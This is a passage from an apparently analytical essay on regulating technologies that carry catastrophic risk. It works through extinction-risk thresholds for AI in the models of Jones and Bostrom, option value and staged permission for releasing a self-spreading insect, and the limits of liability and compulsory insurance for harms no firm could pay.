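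Refusal often has the advantage of being easier to reverse. A regulator who wrongly bans a new crop can lift the ban next year, though that won't help anyone who has already starved. She can't correct the mistake of permitting an organism that nobody can recall. This advantage disappears if the ban is likely to become permanent, or if the danger that the technology would have prevented arrives before the ban is lifted.

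She should also apply the same standard of evidence to both sides, as Steel's consistency test requires. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that very advanced AI might prevent most of these deaths. The number of deaths is not in doubt, but they count against refusing the technology only as far as there is evidence that it would prevent them, and that evidence is about as speculative as the evidence that it would kill everyone.

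### One-off risks and risks that build up

The release of an organism is mostly a one-off risk, because if nothing goes wrong at the start, most of the danger has passed. Nuclear war and natural pandemics are risks that accumulate, because humanity faces them again every year. To compare the two kinds, a regulator has to add them up over the same period. Suppose the background risk of extinction is b a year for n years. An action carries a one-off risk p and, if it succeeds, lowers the background risk to c a year. The total risks are then:

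without the action: 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

with the action: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ

Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century equals about 0.18% a year. Much of that risk comes from AI, so a regulator deciding about AI would have to subtract that part, but can use the full figure for another technology. If the technology would halve the background risk, the highest one-off risk worth taking depends on how long the background risk would otherwise last.

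| How long the background danger lasts | Total risk without the technology | One-off risk at which the totals are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 100 years | 17% | 9% |
| 1,000 years | 84% | 60% |

A technology that would end the background danger but has a 5% chance of killing everyone would therefore make humanity safer if the danger would otherwise last a century, but not if people would otherwise remove it within a decade by other means. A collider does not change the background danger, so any risk it carries adds to the total, and only benefits other than safety can justify it.

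The distinction also matters for timing. Bostrom describes an earlier model by Binder in which waiting reduces a one-off risk while the background risk continues. In this model, people should launch once the proportional yearly gain in safety falls to the yearly background risk. If a successful launch would end a background risk of 0.18% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the one-off risk by more than about 0.18 percentage points.

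### Growth against extinction

Jones's estimates of how much danger people should accept in return for wealth come from two models. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with a risk that accumulates. Each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure he made up for illustration. Society should go on using AI as long as:

g / δ > v

Here g is the growth rate, δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, v is about 6, which is below the g/δ of 10, so society should start. But v rises as people get richer, and society should stop when it reaches 10. With log utility, that takes 40 years. By then people consume 55 times as much as they do today and have run a 33% total risk of extinction. With a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, v rises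 much faster, and society should stop after 4.5 years, when the total risk is 4%.

Under log utility, raising the danger from 1% to 2% a year lowers g/δ to 5 and cuts the time society should use AI from forty years to none. Poorer people would accept more danger. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of her consumption, so she would gain from using AI even at 2% a year.

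Jones's other model has a one-off risk, which is closer to a regulator's decision. Let U₀ be society's welfare if it refuses AI and U₁ its welfare if AI succeeds, with extinction counting as zero. Society should accept when:

(1 − δ) × U₁ > U₀, or δ < 1 − U₀ / U₁

The highest acceptable risk therefore depends only on how much better success is than refusal. With a coefficient of 2, Jones's welfare formula reduces to:

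U = 7/D − 1/(D + g)

D is the discount rate plus the mortality rate, or 2%. The 7 is the most that a year of life can be worth, so 7/D, or 350, is the welfare of people who are infinitely rich. The other term is the welfare people lose because their wealth is finite. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI and 10% growth, welfare is about 341.7. The cut-off is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite wealth tomorrow would raise welfare only to 350 and the cut-off to 7.1%.

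If AI also improves medicine and cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years and D falls to 1.5%. Welfare then rises to 458 and the cut-off to 29%.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

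Jones's 2025 slides give "2% or less" for coefficients of both 2 and 3, while his working paper gives 4.9% for a coefficient of 2. With either figure, accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction for wealth alone makes sense only under close to log utility. The 25% to 30% figures don't depend on that assumption. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", so a ceiling on the value of wealth doesn't reduce the gain from living longer.

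Discounting the future less can move the cut-off either way. With a coefficient of 2 and infinite wealth, it lowers the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1%, because people place more value on the future that extinction would destroy. If AI also halves mortality, discounting less instead raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%, because every later generation also benefits from longer lives. In Jones's model, refusing AI means 2% growth and a life expectancy of 100 years forever, so the 91% figure depends on the assumption that people who refuse AI will never find another way to halve mortality.

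Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people consider the first worse and that their view could lead to lower cut-offs. Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars is one reason to set them lower.

### Paying to reduce the danger

A regulator may be able to reduce the risk. In his 2025 paper on spending, Jones assumes that someone will build the technology and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. His main case has a 1% chance of extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

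He also ran ten million simulations with other values for the danger, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. Spending nothing is best when:

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ (xi) is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is the value of removing that risk, in years of GDP. In the main case, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and the money would be better spent elsewhere. The argument for large budgets therefore depends on safety research working, which is harder to establish than the value of a life.

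Counting one future generation as large as the present one, instead of none, raises the main result to 29.5% of GDP. A 1% risk would pass every cut-off in the table above, but at these values it would still be wrong to permit the technology without paying to reduce the danger.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to years of life instead of wealth. His subject is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he counts only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, only about 0.07% of people would die each year, and life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

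(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

This is Jones's condition with years in place of welfare, since 1 − 40/1,400 is about 97%. If success raised people's remaining years only from 40 to 60, the figure would be about 33%.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and will probably die soon without it. He rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette. The surgery comparison works for a person's own chances of survival, but it leaves out the loss of everyone else, since a patient's children and country survive a failed operation.

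Bostrom's 97% is the level of risk above which a launch would shorten the average remaining life of people now alive. He doesn't offer it as an acceptable risk all things considered, and he writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a reply to a critic under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and therefore worth working out separately.

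### How long to wait

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models let people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Waiting costs lives, because some people die before the launch who might otherwise have lived for centuries. The best time to launch is when the chance of disaster has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (0.07%), and r is the rate at which safety improves. Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone and research cuts that chance by a tenth each year. Then r is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, after 9.4 years.

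Other versions change how people value the extra years. Discounting makes distant centuries count for less, which weakens the reason to hurry. The reason is stronger if life after the launch would be better as well as longer. Concave utility means that each additional year adds less value than the one before. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The table applies these changes one after another to the same example.

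| Version of the model | Best delay | Chance of killing everyone at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Also, life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Also, concave utility | 8.4 years | 21% |

These changes move the date by only a few years, but the speed of safety research matters more. If research halved the danger every year, the best delay would be 3.9 years. If it cut the danger by only 1% a year, people who don't discount should launch at once, because waiting would gain them too little, while people with a 3% discount rate should wait 29 years.

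The model probably overestimates the harm of waiting. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it implies 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. At that rate, his formula gives a best delay of about 20 years instead of 9.4. The rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so the best delay lies somewhere in between.

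In a more detailed version, Bostrom supposes that researchers would learn fastest once they could study the finished system. On that assumption, people should often build it quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He also warns that attempts to pause could do harm. The work might move to less careful countries or to the military, hardware improvements might accumulate and cause a sudden jump later, or a short pause might become a permanent ban. A regulator who can stop only the developers in her own country should therefore count the danger from everyone else when she estimates the risk that would remain if she stopped them.

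### What the 97% depends on

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach in *Full speed ahead!*. He argues that Bostrom leaves out future people and then treats the living as if they cared about little except their own wellbeing. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. A critic commenting on the online version of the paper made a similar point, that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

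Bostrom had partly anticipated this. He accepts that an old person may want to delay the launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want to hurry it for hers, so he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. This addresses concern for living relatives, but he left the wish for humanity to continue for a separate analysis. Another critic pointed out that by this reasoning any earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. If one had done so and failed, nobody now alive would have been born, and the model would not count that as a loss.

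Bostrom also says his probability can stand for the expected share of people who die. Under this reading, the model makes a launch acceptable even if it is certain to kill 97 of every 100 people, provided the other three can expect to live another 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would permit that, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to what people may do to one another, even if only people alive today count.

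The 97% figure also depends on particular premises. The table changes one premise at a time and gives the new highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. The two rows that count future people assume that success lengthens only the lives of people now alive.

| Change to Bostrom's simple model | Highest risk |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Success adds only 20 years of life | 33% |
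| People discount future years at 3% a year | 44% |
| Future people count, and humanity has six more centuries | 69% |
| Future people count, and there could be 10¹⁶ of them | About 1 in 90,000 |
| Safer medical technology would bring the same 1,400 years | Zero |

Counting future people doesn't always favour refusal. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could help people avoid wars and defend themselves against engineered diseases. If it removed those dangers permanently, future generations would gain enormously from a successful launch, but they would lose very little from a delay. Suppose again that the danger of a launch starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, that the other dangers add up to 0.18% a year, and that a successful launch would end those other dangers. Someone who wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival should then wait about 32 years, until the risk of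 the launch is below 2%.

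## Waiting, testing in stages and keeping the ability to stop

A refusal is usually easier to reverse than a permission, so a regulator who refuses for now can still act on what she learns later. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it with the example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to clear-cut logging. They argued that if logging would destroy the forest for good, it is worth paying something to wait for missing information, as *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) explains. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied a ring highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. It proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if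 they are not risk-averse.

### When a positive expected value is not enough

Suppose a project gains 10 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is not, and the chance that it is unsafe is 0.5%. Its expected value is 99.5% of 10 minus 0.5% of 1,000, or 4.95. Refusing the project yields 0, so permitting it is better than refusing it. The regulator could also order a year of research first, which would cut the gain from 10 to 9. If the research is certain to show whether the project is safe, she will permit it only if it is, and the expected value rises to 99.5% of 9, or about 8.96.

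Research is rarely that reliable. Let d be the chance that it detects the hazard if there is one, and assume for now that it never raises a false alarm. If she permits the project whenever it passes, the expected value of waiting is:

8.955 − 5 × (1 − d)

| Chance of detecting the hazard | Risk that remains after a pass | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 3.96 |
| 10% | 0.45% | 4.46 |
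| 20% | 0.4% | 4.96 |
| 50% | 0.25% | 6.46 |
| 100% | 0% | 8.96 |

Acting at once is worth 4.95, so waiting stops paying when the chance of detection falls below about 20%.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the general formula. The option value is:

E[max(act, hold back)] − max(E[act], E[hold back])

The left-hand term is the average result if the regulator learns the truth first and picks the better choice in each case. The other term is the average result if she must make a single choice knowing only the averages. In the example the two terms are 8.955 and 3.955, so perfect research has an option value of 5, which is the whole expected loss from the hazard. Research that detects the hazard with probability d is worth 5 × d, and the delay loses about 1. Fisher shows that option value is never negative, because someone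 who learns more can still make the choice she would have made otherwise.

The 20% figure depends on the other numbers. If the research also wrongly flags a safe project as dangerous 10% of the time, the required chance of detecting a real hazard rises to 38%. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, acting at once has an expected value of about −40, so the regulator must choose between research and refusal. Passing the test then justifies permission only if the research had at least an 82% chance of catching the hazard. A weak test can therefore be a good reason to delay a moderately dangerous project but far too weak to justify permitting a very dangerous one.

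Waiting also has no option value if nobody will learn anything. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts option value only if there is an opportunity to learn more. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay can also mean losing the chance to act. If the project in the example has more than a 45% chance of becoming impossible during the year of research, the regulator should not wait even for a perfect test.

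### Irreversible harm on both sides

Sunstein turned this reasoning into his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should spend money or take precautions now to keep the option of preventing it later. The American judge Richard Posner, for example, described early cuts in greenhouse gases as buying an option to slow global warming more cheaply in the future.

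The principle is much milder than the Wingspread rule. Under it, a regulator should pay a premium for flexibility, and the size of the premium depends on the details. But Sunstein stresses that precautions can be irreversible too. A power company that builds cleaner plants cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. This sunk cost is a reason to delay the precaution until more is known. American courts have faced the same problem with forests. An order blocking a logging road may protect a wild area, but if it also stops loggers from removing diseased trees, the infection can spread through national forests.

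Deaths during a delay are also irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not settle whether to wait. Suppose a vaccine would save 100,000 lives a year and carries a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, or 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive. Delaying it for a year of research that removed the risk entirely would prevent those 8,000 expected deaths but allow 100,000 others, more than twelve times as many. Counting future generations could reverse this comparison.

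A common argument for delay, that richer descendants can deal with the problem later, fails when the threat is extinction, because there would be no descendants. The economist Thomas Schelling objected to making today's relatively poor generation pay for the problems of its richer descendants, who will also know more. His objection is serious when the damage is gradual.

### Does the prospect of learning justify caution now?

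If scientists will know more in ten years, people should keep their options open until then for some decisions, but not for others. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares people who face the same uncertainty today but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision.

His simplest case is an all-or-nothing act that nobody can reverse. Better information later can only raise the value of holding back, because the decision-maker can still use it, and it adds nothing to the value of committing now. So if holding back is best when she expects to learn a little, it is also best when she expects to learn a lot. Epstein found the same for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave and a producer who can order equipment early at a lower price. The more each expects to learn, the less the planner paves and the less the producer orders in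 advance.

Households that expect better information about investments may save more or less as a result. They have a reason to save more so that they can use the information. But they can also expect to invest better, and being better off later is a reason to spend more today. In Epstein's model, they save more if their coefficient of relative risk aversion (η) is below one and less if η is above one.

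Pollution that builds up resembles saving more than it resembles the all-or-nothing act. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, modelled a useful substance whose harm depends on how much people have consumed in total. They asked whether people who expect to learn more about the harm should consume less of it now. For broad classes of cases, the answer is yes only if:

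P > 2A

A is absolute risk aversion, or how strongly someone dislikes a gamble, and P is prudence, or how much more someone saves when their future becomes riskier. With the standard utility function, A is η/c and P is (η + 1)/c, where c is consumption, so the condition holds only if η is below one. If η is 2, a common value, people who expect scientists to learn more should use more of the substance now, as long as they can later reduce the accumulated stock as far as they like.

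If people cannot remove the pollution later, they have another reason for caution, because they might learn that they need to. In one numerical example with η at 0.5, the best initial consumption was 10 units if people would learn nothing more. If research would shift the odds of the more harmful case from 50–50 to either 70–30 or 30–70, the best initial consumption fell to 4 units when the pollution could be removed and to less than 2 when it could not. With η at 2, the two effects worked in opposite directions, and better research raised consumption in some cases and lowered it in others. Gollier and colleagues also cite work by the economist Charles Kolstad in which the investment in pollution control is the irreversible step, so expecting to learn more is a reason to do less about pollution now.

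*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to move consumption between periods. In the standard utility function, that again means a high η.

Permitting a self-spreading organism is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing act, so the prospect of learning more is always a reason to wait, though what is lost by delaying may outweigh it. This argument is weaker for a technology whose harm grows with use, such as a pesticide, and a regulator who uses it in such a case should be able to explain why the damage would be hard to reverse.

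### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

All of this assumes that people learn more as time passes. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a similar assumption about technologies such as generative AI and conclude that society should adopt them gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms show up only when people use the technology. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of society that has adopted the technology, so society learns nothing about harms by waiting to adopt it.

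Suppose adopting a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, the harm would be 10 if it exists, and both periods count equally. If people cannot learn whether the harm exists, adoption is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below 10%. If they can abandon the technology after discovering the harm, working through Gans's model gives a cut-off of about 18%, and they should adopt it everywhere at once to find out soonest. If they cannot abandon it and the chance of harm is 10%, the best plan is to adopt it in half of society first and extend it only if no harm appears.

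This is a good argument for trying out technologies whose harms people can survive. Gans mainly has in mind lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. In his model, half the adoption causes half the damage. That is not true of an organism that will spread everywhere from a single release, so people "learning by doing" would discover the danger only through the catastrophe itself.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two ways of learning. It considers a firm that knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. The best protection against the worst case is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the scale of the technology at each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The firm may go slower than the cap without penalty, because if private information makes even a firm that cares less about the harm hold back, society has at least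 as much reason to want it to hold back. The paper leaves open who should set the cap and how to enforce it.

### A permission in stages

Granting permission in stages applies the same idea to a single project, but dividing a project into steps does not by itself keep any choice open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that a sequence of decisions counts as an option only if there is a credible right to stop or continue, the possible loss is limited, and a real decision remains to be made later.

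Take the company that wants to release a self-spreading insect to wipe out a crop pest. The regulator could set out the whole path before the first test:

| Stage | What the company may do | Evidence that allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Contained test | Keep the insects in sealed enclosures with local plants and animals | They attack only the pest, none escape, and independent reviewers find no credible way for them to spread worldwide |
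| Limited release | Release sterile insects, then fertile ones on a remote island | They spread no faster than forecast, and the company has removed them from part of the island |
| Monitoring | Keep the island population but release no more | The period has outlasted the slowest harm that scientists consider plausible, and the monitors have shown that they can find problems |
| Wider release | Release insects in one region at a time | Results match the forecast in each region, and removal still works at the new scale |

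A contained test gives only weak evidence that a disaster is very unlikely. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Three hundred enclosure trials without a failure therefore rule out a failure rate above 1%, but ruling out one in a billion would take about three billion trials, which nobody could run. The test can show that the company understands the insect correctly, but independent safety arguments are still needed to rule out a global disaster. The risks of all the stages also count toward the same overall limit.

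Monitoring is useful only if the monitors would notice the harm. The regulator can test this by having someone release a few marked, harmless insects outside the permitted area without telling the monitors. If the monitors find 3 out of 20, their chance of detection is about 15%, which is too low to justify the wait in the earlier example.

A stop rule should specify what ends the release, such as one fertile insect beyond the island or one attack on another species, and who must then do what. It should be in place before anyone has results to defend. Sunstein calls the benefit of binding oneself "precommitment value", and his example is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. A stop rule is compatible with keeping options open, because the regulator can decide in advance how she will respond to evidence and still let the evidence determine what happens. If the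 rule is too rigid, a false alarm could end a release that would have prevented a famine. She can reduce that risk by requiring an immediate halt followed by a review, instead of a permanent ban.

A release can be reversed only if the insects are removed faster than they breed. If their number doubles every month, and it takes six months to notice a problem and start removing them, there will be 64 times as many by then. Clearing a thousand insects from a small plot doesn't show that a company can clear 64,000 from the surrounding country. The company should show that it can remove as many insects as there could be by the time anyone responds, and the regulator should keep each release small enough that the company can do so.

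### Where staging fails

**Hazards that appear only at full scale.** If a product kills one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people has only about a 10% chance of producing a death. Larger trials help detect rare harms like this, but not harms that depend on the total amount in use. For example, the carbon dioxide from one trial power station would have warmed the planet too little to measure, however long anyone watched. Scientists can predict such effects from theory and calculation, so a regulator should ask for a forecast of full-scale effects before treating a successful trial as reassuring.

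**Harms that appear too late to undo.** Gollier and colleagues recall that physicians in the mid-1980s were unsure whether blood products could transmit AIDS. Patients who received infected products in the meantime could not undo the infection. People likewise went on accumulating exposure to asbestos while scientists were unsure whether it caused cancer. Fast growth makes such delays more dangerous. If a harm takes ten years to appear and use doubles every two years, 32 times as many people will be using the product when the earliest users fall ill as at the start. Expansion should therefore be slow enough for the slowest plausible harm to appear before many more people are exposed, though this may not be commercially viable when the delay is ten years.

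**Tests that are themselves the dangerous act.** Exploding a bomb was not a safe way to find out whether the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere. But measuring how readily nitrogen fuses didn't require a bomb, and physicists later did it at Oak Ridge. If permission had been granted in stages, they would have made this measurement before the test.

The same problem can arise with AI if training a more capable model is itself dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates this "step hazard" from the "state hazard" of continuing to run existing models. A pause in development stops only the step hazard, and it comes too late if developers have already exceeded the acceptable risk. In Gan's scenario, based on the judgments of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Even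 with all their computing power devoted to that research, developers would need at least 17 months to reduce the danger enough. If the research were half as productive as assumed, they would need more than 34 months, but the scenario allows only 30 before a rival might catch up. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator cannot know beforehand whether a safe sequence of steps would fit within the time available.

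**Sponsors may be unwilling to stop a project once it has started.** In *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, a 1989 case about development in a pristine area, the American judge Stephen Breyer reasoned that if officials start a project before studying its effects, a later study might come too late to change their minds, because of a "psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built", as Sunstein quotes him. Courts should therefore count the early commitment as a possible irreparable harm when they decide whether to halt work. Competition also makes stopping harder. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy, where a firm that stops alone may lose its business to one that carries on.

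Regulators may also lose the will to enforce a limit once a technology is widely used, which Koh and Sanguanmoo say is one way a policy can unravel. A regulator can make this less likely by letting permission for each stage expire on a fixed date, so that the project stops unless someone gives a reason to continue. The date has to come before the sponsor builds the factories for the next stage, while stopping is still cheap. It also has to come while stopping is still possible, since letting a permit expire won't stop an organism that is already breeding in the wild.

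## Liability and insurance for damage no one could pay

Permission in stages works only if the regulator notices trouble in time. A firm that has to pay for any harm it does has its own reason to look for trouble, and it usually knows its technology better than the regulator does. It will buy a $200,000 safety system that prevents $500,000 of expected harm, as the Hand formula requires, but it won't, and shouldn't, spend another $300,000 to prevent a further $100,000 of expected harm.

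In *Liability for accidents*, Shavell (2008), an economist at Harvard Law School, writes this as a choice of the level of care x that minimises:

x + p(x) × h

Here x is what the firm spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. The level of care that minimises this sum is best for both the firm and society. This is true under strict liability, where the firm pays for all the harm it causes. It is also true under negligence, where the firm pays only if it took less care than the court requires, as long as the court requires the right amount. But under negligence, a firm that takes the required care owes nothing however many factories it runs, so it may run too many.

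### The judgment-proof problem

All of this assumes the firm can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed what happens when it can't. Someone who owns $30,000 has no more reason to avoid an accident with a $100,000 liability than one with a $30,000 liability, because she loses everything either way.

Suppose a firm with $50 billion in assets wants to run a project that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of harm. That harm is equivalent to ten million deaths at the American value of a statistical life. The expected loss is $10 billion. But the firm can't lose more than $50 billion, so it expects to pay only $5 million, and it won't spend more than that on prevention. A precaution that costs $100 million and halves the danger would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $2.5 million in expected liability.

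The firm will also run projects that it ought to abandon. If this project earns $1 billion, the firm gains $995 million on average, while the world as a whole loses $9 billion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the firm, the firm has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets. An emergency plan that limited the damage to $1 trillion would be worth $9.9 billion to everyone else but nothing to the firm.

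Extinction would leave no court and no claimant, so the expected payment falls from $5 million to zero. Managers have other reasons to avoid it, since they would die too. The law professor Gabriel Weil acknowledges this in the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, but he doubts that they would give their own deaths as much weight as the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of all future civilisation deserve.

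### When regulation beats liability

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compares suing firms afterwards with setting rules for them beforehand. In the model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the average. She therefore sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Liability makes use of what each firm knows, but a firm facing only liability takes the care that would suit a harm of:

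q × min(h, y)

Here y is the firm's assets and q is the chance that someone sues it after an accident. If q is 1, the firm in the example prepares for a $50 billion disaster, which is 1/2,000 the size of the real one. If q is a half, it prepares for a $25 billion disaster. For extinction, q is zero, so the firm doesn't prepare at all.

Regulation does better than liability if firms are unlikely enough to be sued, if they could pay for little enough of the harm, or if they are so alike that one standard suits them all. Liability alone is best if firms can pay in full and are always sued. Between these cases, using both works best, and the regulator can set a somewhat lower standard than she otherwise would because the more dangerous firms will exceed it for fear of being sued. But if a suit is very unlikely or firms could pay very little, as in the extreme case of total loss, no firm does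 more than the standard requires, and liability adds nothing. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a companion paper also by Shavell (1983), adds administrative costs to the comparison and concludes that societies already combine the two in roughly this way, leaving typical accidents mainly to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

The model assumes that the regulator knows the average danger and which precautions reduce it. With an unprecedented technology, she may know neither. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) makes this its main objection to regulating AI. It argues that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so no regulator could write rules that would ensure safety, short of a global ban above some level of capability. This is a good argument against relying on detailed safety rules,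 but a weaker one against requiring a permit. A regulator can refuse a permit without knowing how to make the project safe, especially if the burden of proof is on the applicant. The state can also fine or imprison people for starting without a permit, before a catastrophe could destroy the courts.

### Compulsory insurance

The obvious remedy is a law requiring the firm to insure against the whole $100 trillion loss. A fairly priced policy would cost $10 billion, which the firm could afford, and would make it face the full expected loss before it began. The firm won't buy enough insurance voluntarily, because all but $5 million of that premium would cover losses it would never have paid anyway.

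Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the arithmetic for someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, her expected liability is $1,000. If the law makes her buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. Her incentive to be careful then depends on whether the insurer can observe her precautions and price them. If it can, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves her $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance. If it can't, the cover protects her whether or not she is careful, and she may take less care than she would uninsured. An insurer can check whether a laboratory has installed an airlock more easily than whether its staff are well trained.

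For a global disaster, the larger difficulty is that the insurer couldn't cover the damage either. Weil believes current policies top out at around $10 billion. Adding that to the firm's own $50 billion raises the expected payment from $5 million to $6 million. Pooling doesn't help much either. An insurer that sold a thousand $100 trillion policies at the fair price would collect $10 trillion, a tenth of what it would owe on a single claim.

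Weil still wants to require insurance, with the amount rising as AI models become more dangerous. Before deploying a system, a developer would have to persuade a cautious insurer to cover it or investors to put up the capital. That could screen out some reckless projects even if the policy covered only a small part of the worst-case damage.

### Strict liability

Strict liability makes a firm liable for the harm it causes even if a court would find its precautions reasonable, but the firm still can't pay more than it has. Weil prefers strict liability for AI because a court would struggle to say what reasonable care means in such a technical field. A negligence rule also requires only established safety practices, so it gives a developer no reason to discover better ones.

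Negligence has one advantage over strict liability when firms can't pay for the damage they cause. Suppose a precaution costs $4 million and halves the danger in the example. Under strict liability, the firm won't buy it because it saves the firm only $2.5 million. If a court would treat the precaution as sufficient care under negligence, the firm will buy it, because doing so frees the firm from liability and saves the whole $5 million. The advantage is tiny here, since even under negligence the firm won't spend more than $5 million on a precaution worth billions.

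Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability can leave the people it protects worse off. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If AI companies become liable for every injury, they will insure against the same losses and pass the premiums on in their prices, so the public pays twice for the same cover. If strict liability prevented $20 million of injuries a year but added $30 million to the total cost of insurance, people would be safer but $10 million worse off. The courts are also expensive, using up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, according to estimates cited by Shavell.

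Geistfeld's argument about duplicate insurance is a serious one for ordinary injuries, though whether it holds for AI depends on figures that nobody yet has. It hardly applies to a $100 trillion disaster, because neither the victims nor the firm would have insurance on that scale. A legislature that accepted the argument could keep negligence for everyday harms and still hold developers strictly liable for the largest ones.

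### Bonds and minimum assets

A regulator could require the firm to deposit money in advance and return it if no harm occurred. This would counter a common evasion, in which the firm might put its project into a subsidiary that owns only $100 million, reducing the expected payment from $5 million to $10,000. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay, but a deposit is more certain.

A deposit can't exceed what the firm has, though. Even if the firm deposited all $50 billion, it would still expect to lose only $5 million of it to claims. Tying up the money would cost $2.5 billion a year at 5% interest, which would discourage the project, but the firm would pay this whether or not it was careful.

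Shavell identifies another drawback of minimum asset requirements. A chemical plant might be able to do a few million dollars of damage but have an expected loss of only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay the $100,000 and who might run the plant quite safely. He therefore finds that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. For a $100 trillion harm, a full requirement would exclude every firm in the world, which would amount to a ban.

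### The nuclear bargain

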